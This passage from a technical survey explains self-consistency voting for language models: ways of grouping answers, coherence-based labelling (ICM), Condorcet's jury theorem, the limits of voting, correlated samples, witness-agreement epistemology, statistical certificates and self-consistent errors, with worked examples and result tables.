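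The results depend on how strictly the system groups answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. One sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

The same problem can change which answer wins a vote. Suppose ten samples give "1 October 1998" three times, "1998" twice, "In 1998" once, "1999" twice and "In 1999" twice.

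| Grouping rule | Largest group | Share | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | "1 October 1998" | 0.3 | yes |
| Entailment in both directions | "1999", "In 1999" | 0.4 | no |
| Entailment in either direction | all answers that give 1998 | 0.6 | yes |

Both the answer and the apparent confidence change although the samples stay the same. The loosest rule does best here, but it would group "1998" with either "1 October 1998" or "1 May 1998", even though those two dates contradict each other.

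No grouping method is clearly the best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared human groupings of answers with those from a large language model, an entailment classifier and a similarity measure. Agreement with the human groupings ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, and none of the three methods scored highest on every metric.

### Comparing learned embeddings

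Entailment checks require many comparisons, and Universal Self-Consistency requires the model to read all the answers again. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) instead reduces each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method adds six special tokens to the end of every response and averages the model's internal values at those tokens. Training adjusts only these tokens, so that responses with the same final answer get similar embeddings and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The training uses the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct.

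The system then compares every pair of responses and returns the one with the highest score:

score of response i = average over the other responses j of exp(similarity of i and j ÷ 0.5)

A response with similarity 1 adds about 7.4 to the sum, while one with similarity 0 adds 1, so close neighbours dominate the score and outliers have little effect.

Oh and Lee drew ten responses per question from three open models. The table gives their average scores in percent on six short-answer tests and on a group of long-answer tasks, including summaries and computer programs.

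| Model | Short: one sample | Short: ordinary vote | Short: Universal | Short: Latent | Long: Universal | Long: Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

Latent Self-Consistency matches the ordinary vote on short answers and beats Universal Self-Consistency by less than one point on long ones. Its main advantage is speed, since it added at most 0.9% to the running time, while Universal Self-Consistency added between 7% and 18%.

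It also chooses from the majority more often. Oh and Lee used GPT-4.1 to judge whether its choice belonged to the largest group of responses on programming problems with Qwen3-8B. It did 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a simpler method based on shared words. However, the programs chosen by the simpler method were correct slightly more often (80.3% against 79.3%).

Oh and Lee also measured calibration, on Llama 3.1 8B only. The table shows the expected calibration error.

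| Test | Ordinary vote | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| MMLU | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| MATH | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| HumanEval (programs) | not applicable | 0.170 |
| TruthfulQA (free text) | not applicable | 0.217 |

The paper describes these estimates as well calibrated. That is fair for most of the short-answer tests, but not for the free-text answers to TruthfulQA, where the calibration error was 0.217. The TruthfulQA figure needs particular caution because the paper gives two very different truthfulness scores for the same model and method, 43.5% and 76.7%. On MATH, the calibration error was nearly twice that of the ordinary vote.

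### Voting on single claims in long answers

A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect claims, so choosing a whole answer keeps its errors and loses correct claims that appear only in the other samples. The alternative is to vote on each claim.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues split fifty sampled answers into sentences, group sentences with similar embeddings, discard groups below a minimum size, and have the model merge one sentence from each remaining group into a new answer. Suppose ten answers about the causes of climate change all mention fossil fuels, eight mention deforestation and two mention volcanic eruptions. With a minimum group size of three, the merged answer includes fossil fuels and deforestation but leaves out volcanic eruptions, even though that claim may be true.

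A single ChatGPT response contained 37.1% of the expected answers on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. The response whose sentences had the most support from other samples contained 39.1%, and the merged answer contained 44.1%. Choosing the groups by checking them against Wikipedia passages instead of counting votes raised this to 45.0%.

The merged answers were also 1.8 times as long as single responses, and a longer text has more chances to include an expected answer. When a separate question-answering model looked for the answers in the text, the improvement was smaller, with single responses scoring 29.3 points and merged answers 32.2. Neither measure counts false claims in the rest of the text, so the results show that merging recovers more of the expected information, but not that the merged answers are more accurate overall.

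*Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) builds a new answer from the parts that samples agree on. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) scores agreement between whole answers, sentences or factual claims, because some sentences carry little information.

Biographies posed a further difficulty for Farquhar and colleagues. If a model writes the next sentence of a biography several times, one version may describe the person's family and another their profession, without the two contradicting each other. The researchers therefore extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely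 to be true.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least three properties:

- **Repetition:** the model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again. Self-consistency and all the methods above rely on this.
- **Rewording:** the model gives the same answer when the question has the same meaning but different words.
- **Coherence:** the model's answers to different questions can all be true together.

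A model can have one without another. Suppose it gives these answers ten times out of ten:

| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno |
| Name the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. | Michio Sugeno |
| In which year did Michio Sugeno receive the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award? | 2011 |

The model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated or reworded, but its answers across the prompts are incoherent unless Sugeno won twice. The vote share is 1.0 for every prompt, so sampling more answers would not reveal the problem. If the model had answered "Kazuo Tanaka" to the first two prompts and given 2010 as the year of Tanaka's award, its answers would be coherent but wrong.

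Real models also contradict themselves, and often do so again when the test is repeated. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then to solve the new question. Some models answered the original question correctly and rewrote it successfully, but then chose another option. The researchers ran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of a test's runs gave that test's most common result.

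Coherence also applies to degrees of confidence. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the two add up to 1.2, which no probability distribution allows. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how far a set of such numbers is from the nearest valid distribution. People disagree about whether language models ought to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that their training text is generally incoherent, so it is unclear why a model of that text should be coherent.

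### Choosing answers that fit together

A system can use coherence to choose answers to many questions at once. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, does this for claims that are either true or false. It starts with unlabelled claims, for example proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

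score = α × sum over claims of ln P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label after reading all the others. The last term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

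Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set False, True, False, True scores highest because it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness. The opposite set, True, False, True, False, is also logically consistent, so the result depends on what the model learned in training.

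If only predictability is scored, giving every claim the same label is an easy way to score well. The penalty for contradictions may be too small to prevent this. Suppose the model predicts each of four sensible labels with probability 0.90, but each label with probability 0.95 if all four are True. With α at 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the sensible set scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.90, or about −21. The all-True set scores higher, at about −10 before the penalty and −14 after it, counting each contradictory pair in both orders. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

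The search is similar to simulated annealing, a standard method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
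4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d / T), where T starts at 10 and decreases.
5. Repeat from step 2.

At the start, the search accepts a drop of 5 points with probability 0.61. After a thousand steps, the temperature T is about 1.3 and the probability is 0.02. Because the search can return to earlier claims, it can correct wrong initial labels. With Llama 8B on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all eight initial labels were wrong.

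Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and tested them on new claims. They compared ICM with training on reference labels and on GPT-4o's majority label from ten samples per claim. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o vote | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
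| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM's results came close to those from training on correct labels, and it beat the vote by nine points on TruthfulQA, although GPT-4o had already received extensive training on human feedback. The vote considered each claim separately, while ICM used the relations between claims. Each reference label in the third row came from a single human annotator, so noise in those labels may explain part of ICM's lead.

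The contradiction rule mattered less than mutual predictability on some tasks. Removing the rule lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on the helpfulness task the search then almost always gave every item the same label. An earlier method by Burns and colleagues, which used logical consistency without mutual predictability, reached only 63.0% on TruthfulQA.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains mutual predictability as an approximation to the joint probability of all the labels, which is harder to maximise. The two can differ considerably. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to two claims both being true and 0.5 to both being false. Each label then predicts the other perfectly, so both sets of labels get the best possible score for mutual predictability, although each set has a joint probability of only 0.5.

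ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the task revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The basic method also needs all labelled examples to fit in the prompt, so for longer texts the researchers used repeated training instead. They could not rule out that Llama had seen the public test sets in its original training, though its accuracy without any examples was close to chance.

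### Consistency and known medical mistakes

Greater coherence across prompts does not necessarily make a model safer to use. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all older than the current generation. In each of twelve tests, a model produced something meant to have a given property, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judged whether its output had that property. The score was the rate of agreement between the two steps, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

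They compared these scores with MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of language model errors that physicians had confirmed. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the known mistakes. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116, so a rise of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

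The association holds between models, but when the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334. A model's relative consistency across concepts therefore did not reliably predict where it would make mistakes, although the standard error is too large to rule out a modest effect.

The figure of 440 pairs overstates the evidence because the comparison is between only ten models. Allowing for the dependence among pairs raised the p-value from below one in a million to 0.036. Much of the association also came from a single test, in which a model wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judged it. The study measured whether models agree with their own earlier output, not how often repeated samples match, so it does not show that answers with a high vote share are more likely to be wrong. It also does not establish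 a cause. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score well on many of these tests without applying any concept consistently, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

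## Why agreement should point to the right answer, and where the argument fails

Every method described so far treats agreement as a sign of correctness, whether it counts identical strings, groups sentences by meaning or looks for labels that fit together. For a vote among samples, the argument runs as follows:

1. Correct reasoning leads to one answer, whichever route it takes.
2. Mistakes lead to many different answers.
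3. Each sample is a separate attempt at the question.
4. Therefore, the most common answer is probably correct.

The question about Henry's bike trip, on which voting corrected PaLM-540B, fits this argument well. Two sound chains of reasoning reached 25 miles by different calculations, while a chain with a mistake might end at 20, 35, 40 or 45. Votes for the correct answer therefore add up, while the wrong votes are split among several answers.

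Correct reasoning leads to one answer only if the question has a single correct answer. The prompt "Name a prime number below 20" has eight, and a model that never makes a mistake could still give each one in an eighth of its samples. Recall questions also fit the premise poorly. A model can't work out who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, so there are no independent routes to the name. Agreement on a name probably reflects how strongly training linked it to the question.

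Whether mistakes scatter depends on how many wrong answers are possible and how likely the model is to give each one. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong chains give the same answer. A question with a numerical answer has far more possible wrong answers, but one easy mistake can still lead most of the wrong chains to the same number. If most chains had made the mistake in PaLM-540B's greedy answer to the bike question, 40 would have won the vote.

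### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known theorem about majority votes. It assumes two possible verdicts and jurors who are each right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding jurors raises the chance that the majority is right, and that chance approaches 1. If p is below one half, adding jurors lowers it towards 0.

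With five votes, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68.3%. For p = 0.4 it gives 31.7%. The table extends the calculation to larger votes. Its last column shows how often at least one sample is correct.

| Samples | Vote right if p = 0.6 | Vote right if p = 0.4 | At least one sample right if p = 0.4 |
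|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 92.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | over 99.9% |

The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. With five samples, the correct answer gets at least three votes 31.7% of the time, as before. It can also win with two votes if the other three samples all differ from one another, or tie if two of them agree. If the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right 50.9% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. With enough samples, the vote is almost always right.

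The correct answer therefore only has to be more probable than each wrong answer taken singly. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on the error that is based on earlier work by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, q that of the most probable wrong answer, m the number of possible answers and b the number of samples. If p is larger than q:

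P(vote wrong) ≤ (m − 1) × (1 − (√p − √q)²)^b

In the example where the correct answer has 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, the chance of a wrong vote is at most 9.1% with 100 samples and 0.3% with 200. A matching bound limits the chance of a correct vote when a wrong answer leads. If a wrong answer has 40% and the correct one 20%, a vote among 100 samples returns the correct answer at most 3.0% of the time.

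Condorcet's theorem also assumes that p is the same for every question. But a model's accuracy can vary greatly between questions, and its average accuracy can then be misleading. Suppose a model gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's condition. Yet a vote among five samples is right on 99.1% of the easier questions and 16.3% of the harder ones, an average of 57.7%. With very many samples, the average falls to 50%, so asking once would be better.

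### The limit of voting

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, a preprint, derive the accuracy that voting approaches as samples are added. The proof is short:

1. For a given question and sampling setting, the model gives each possible answer a fixed probability.
2. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that probability as the number of samples grows.
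3. If one answer is more probable than every other, its share eventually stays above all the others. The vote therefore converges to this answer, the mode.
4. If the mode is correct, the chance that the vote is right approaches 1. If the mode is wrong, it approaches 0.

Averaging over a set of questions gives:

limit of voting accuracy = fraction of questions whose mode is correct

Coverage is the fraction of questions on which at least one sample is correct. If the correct answer to a question has probability p, the chance that it appears among n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. When the mode is wrong but the model sometimes gives the correct answer, more samples make that answer more likely to appear but less likely to win the vote. The columns for p = 0.4 in the table above show both effects.

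Bay and Yearick call this limit a "modal ceiling", but voting accuracy can be above it when there are few samples. In the example with easy and hard yes-or-no questions, accuracy is 60% with one sample and falls toward its limit of 50% as more samples are added.

Bay and Yearick compared voting with coverage on two collections of real samples that other researchers had already released. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per question from two Llama 3 models, and Beeching and colleagues sampled 256 per question from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. All three are open models from 2024, well behind current systems. The table gives percentages.

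| Model | Questions | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

Voting was more accurate than a single sample in every case, but it still fell short of coverage by 13 points for Llama 3 8B and 43 points for Llama 3.2 1B. On the questions that make up this gap, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but the vote returned a different one. A system with a reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker, could identify the correct answers among the 256 samples, but a system without one has no way to do so.

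Coverage overstates what a model can solve, though. Among 10,000 attempts at a question whose answer is a small whole number, a few may reach the right number by faulty reasoning or luck. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the possible gain from better selection.

The MATH-500 samples also provide good evidence that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting over its samples gave the right answer on 45%. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another.

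Bay and Yearick measure this spread with the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Four equally likely answers give 4, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 3.6. The median for the MATH-500 problems was about 13. They describe this as a sharp concentration, since the model had 256 chances to give a different answer, but the answers are still spread widely enough that a correct one can win with a small share of the votes.

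Wrong answers were less scattered in a newer test by Li and Long, who drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500 from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% of problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. But Li and Long report that the correct answer was among the samples and still lost on only 6.6% of problems. On most problems the vote got wrong, the correct answer hadn't appeared, so no rule for choosing among those nine samples could have returned it.

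### How many samples are worth drawing

For Llama 3.2 1B, overall voting accuracy was close to its limit after about 64 samples and changed little afterwards, even though, by the proof, it must fall on every question where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Gains on other questions can hide these losses. There was also little accuracy to lose where the correct answer had a low probability, because it would rarely have won even a small vote. The next section covers tests in which the losses outweighed the gains.

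Extra samples are most useful on questions where the correct answer leads by a small margin, and they do harm where it trails. Li and Long use this to derive the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among questions, but their method requires knowing which answer is correct. They also tested a practical version that estimates the margin from a first round of votes, using Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. At an average of nine samples per question, it made 42 errors, compared with 44 for an equal division. At an average of five, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for an equal division.

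Bay and Yearick suggest raising the limit itself by making the samples more varied, for example with a higher temperature or several different prompts. This can help only if it changes which answer is the mode. They have published a plan for testing the idea and its predictions, but not the results.

### Independent samples from one source

The premise that samples are separate attempts is only partly true. When a system sends the same prompt to a model ten times, the model writes each answer without seeing the others. Bay and Yearick tested whether such samples are independent by comparing five runs of Llama 3.2 1B on the same problems. If something about a run made all its answers to a problem better or worse, the success rate on that problem would vary between runs by more than chance would explain. It varied by barely more than that, and the estimated correlation between samples of the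 same problem, after accounting for the problem's difficulty, was 0.0007.

With all the problems pooled, the correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same problem was 0.40. A sample is right 27% of the time on average, so this correlation means that the second sample is right about 56% of the time when the first is right, and about 16% of the time when the first is wrong.

Both correlations are correct. For a given problem, the probabilities of the answers are fixed and one sample does not affect the next, so the samples are independent for someone who knows those probabilities. Someone who doesn't know them learns about them from every sample. A wrong answer suggests that the model is weak on this problem, so its next answer is also likely to be wrong.

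If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, with some random variation between readings, averaging a hundred readings removes most of the variation but leaves the two-degree error. Likewise, a large vote shows very accurately which answer the model favours. Whether that answer is true depends on the model's training, which all the samples share.

The pooled correlation also limits what repeated sampling can reveal about a model's average accuracy. For n samples of one question with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent samples is:

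effective samples = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent samples can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation in correctness between samples of the same question. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 samples of one question give about as much information about average accuracy as single samples of two different questions. An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore estimate average accuracy better by testing more questions. This limit does not apply to choosing an answer to a particular question, which depends on the model's probabilities for that question.

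*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The study drew thirty samples per question, used ten to pick the leading answer and counted how often the other twenty gave it. The correlation was 0.44 on GSM8K and 0.48 on problems from the AIME competition, although the leading answer received 98% of the later samples on GSM8K and only about 42% on AIME. On AIME, the most common answer among the later samples was correct for only 38% of the problems. The model had just 1,024 tokens for each answer, which may have lowered its accuracy.

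To save computation, some systems sample one opening and then write several continuations of it, so the answers are not independent even for a single question. Suppose 70% of a model's openings to the bike problem lead to 25 and 30% lead to 40. In twenty separate samples, 25 would usually be the most common answer. But a system that samples one opening and continues it twenty times would answer 40 almost unanimously in three cases out of ten. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe this problem but do not measure its size in practice.

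Different models also make correlated errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Kohli in which nine language models acted as judges. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated a closely related question for decades. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, but modern coherentists typically do not claim that coherence makes a belief true (Olsson, 2025, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They therefore need to explain why coherent beliefs should be likely to be true. A standard test case is a group of witnesses who tell the same story.

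C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher, argued in 1946 that witnesses who are individually unreliable can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently. He required each report to have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour dropped this requirement in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as the only plausible explanation.

Probability theory can settle the disagreement in simple cases. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, one of them called Smith, each of whom initially has a 10% chance of being guilty. Each witness who names Smith multiplies the odds of his guilt by:

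P(witness names Smith if he is guilty) ÷ P(witness names Smith if he is innocent)

If a witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine suspects at random, the witness will name an innocent Smith with probability 0.7/9, or about 0.078. Each witness who names Smith therefore multiplies the odds that Smith is guilty by about 3.9. The table gives the probability that Smith is guilty under this assumption and three others.

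| Witnesses | One names Smith | Two name Smith | Three name Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time, errors spread evenly | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Right 10% of the time, errors spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Right 30% of the time, later witnesses copy the first | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Right 30% of the time, all errors name Smith if he is innocent | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Lewis's argument works in the first row, where agreement among three witnesses who are usually wrong makes Smith's guilt 86% likely. In the second row the witnesses are only guessing, and no amount of agreement among them changes the probability. This supports Lewis against BonJour, because agreement can increase credibility only if there is some to begin with. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed witnesses who may be either reliable or guessing, with no way to tell which in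 advance. Agreement can then raise confidence in the witnesses as well as in their story, if there was some chance at the start that they were reliable.

The last row is the most relevant to voting. These witnesses don't copy one another, and each is right as often as those in the first row, but they name Smith whenever they are wrong. Their agreement on Smith is therefore evidence that he is innocent. Agreement can point to the wrong answer even when witnesses are independent and reasonably accurate, if they all tend to make the same mistake.

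Samples from a language model also lack the kind of independence that the first row requires. In that row, once we know who the criminal is, one witness's statement doesn't help us predict what the next will say. With a language model, the first sample helps us predict the next even when we know the correct answer, because it shows which answer the model tends to give to that question. Agreement among the samples therefore raises the probability that an answer is correct only if the model usually tends towards the correct answer. How often it does so has to be measured on questions with known answers.

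Coherence between different claims is a harder case than identical testimony. Lewis called a set of statements "congruent" if each becomes more probable once the others are assumed. Internal Coherence Maximization scores something close to this, mutual predictability, using the model's probabilities. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when the reports are independent and equally credible. A high coherence score may still be useful evidence, as the results for Internal Coherence Maximization suggest, but it needs support from tests on the task in question.

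### What a certificate for a vote guarantees

Statistical methods can attach a guarantee to a vote, and it is easy to misread. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, introduced the Martingale Majority Certificate, a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. After each sample it compares the leading answer with the runner-up and with all the remaining answers combined. It stops when both leads are too large to be a plausible result of chance. The user chooses an error level ε, such as 0.05, and the guarantee is:

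P(answer returned is not the mode) ≤ ε

The guarantee holds even though the system checks the votes after every sample. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe a related method that shows why. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets half of their current money on each new sample. They win the amount they bet if the sample matches the leading answer, which earlier samples have fixed, and lose it otherwise. If that answer has a probability of one half or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore strong evidence that the answer's probability is more than one half. Eight matching samples in a row are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6.

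Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give an approximate number of samples for their certificate, where p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the two leading answers:

samples ≈ 2(p1 + p2) ÷ (p1 − p2)² × ln(1/ε)

At an error level of 0.05, this is about 120 samples for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and about 540 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan argue that the mode is worth seeking because it is the best guess relative to the model's own uncertainty. If the probability a model gives each answer were also the chance that the answer is correct, returning the mode would minimize errors. The certificate does not test that condition. Their summary describes the goal as making the vote "return the correct answer with high confidence", but the guarantee covers only whether the vote returns the mode.

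The certificate can also fail to confirm a correct vote. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) point out in *CITE* that an answer can be the most probable and still not qualify. In the earlier example, the correct answer has 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. Apart from the runner-up, the other two wrong answers add up to 40%. The correct answer therefore has no lead over those two combined, and the system will almost never issue the certificate, however many samples it draws.

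Ota and colleagues' own method, CITE, drops this requirement. It compares a candidate answer with each rival separately and allows for rivals that have not yet appeared. After twenty samples at an error level of 0.05, its bound allows an unseen answer to have a probability of up to about 0.24. The user must name the candidate before sampling, because picking the leading answer from the same votes would bias the test. In a simulation with answer probabilities like those of a language model, CITE certified the mode in 93.2% of trials within 512 samples. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 samples.

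CITE can finish after very few samples when a model rarely changes its answer. On ER-REASON, a set of clinical questions from emergency rooms, it certified the mode of Qwen3-30B's answers at least 98% of the time, after about twelve samples on average. Ota and colleagues state that such a certificate is "logically distinct" from correctness. A hospital that used CITE would know that more samples were unlikely to change the model's preferred answer, but it would not know whether that answer was safe to act on.

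Guarantees about correctness require questions with known answers. Li and Long used 659 labelled GSM8K questions to decide whether to draw one, three, five or nine samples from GPT-4.1 mini. Five samples did best, with an error rate of 3.9%. Their method then gave an upper bound of 10.9%, with 95% confidence, on the error rate for new questions of the same kind. The error rate on 660 further questions was 3.9%.

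The margin is wide partly because there were few labelled questions, and partly because it allows for choosing the best of several options on the same data, which makes the winner look better than it is. In the paper's tests, an ordinary one-sided confidence limit that ignored this selection was too low in up to 22.5% of random splits of the data, when it should have been too low in only 5%. Even the wider bound applies to the average over many questions, not to the chance that a particular answer is right.

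## Questions on which the vote settles on a wrong answer

A vote among enough samples returns the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. Voting can correct errors that vary from sample to sample, but not an error that recurs every time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A vote among these answers has no winner, so a system that declines to answer when the vote share is low would have avoided the mistake. The paper also describes asking the model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. A vote would therefore have returned a wrong answer, with a share of at least 0.5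 because the votes were divided between only two numbers.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday in its training text can't work it out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They argue that later training does not remove the guessing because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". This explains scattered guesses, but not why a model would give the same wrong answer every time.

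### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that the model always repeats a self-consistent error. They identify such errors in four steps:

1. The model answers the question once at temperature zero, and a larger model checks the answer against the reference.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5.
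3. A model trained to recognise entailment compares the answers in pairs, as in semantic entropy.
4. If all 15 samples have the same meaning as the first answer, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise, it is inconsistent.

Under this definition, an error that appears in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent, although it would easily win a vote. Even a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The number of self-consistent errors is therefore lower than the number of questions on which a vote would fail. It also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a single token decides between a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1. All 15 samples are then wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all 15 are wrong 83% of the time.

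Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. They tested nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models thus made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes appeared in every sample.

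Some errors may simply have moved from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one. If a small model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time and a larger one gives it 99% of the time, the error will usually count as inconsistent for the small model and self-consistent for the larger one. Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced by later training, but they did not test the causes.

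They then measured how well existing methods tell wrong answers from correct ones. For each model they built one test set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another in which all were inconsistent errors. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
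| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
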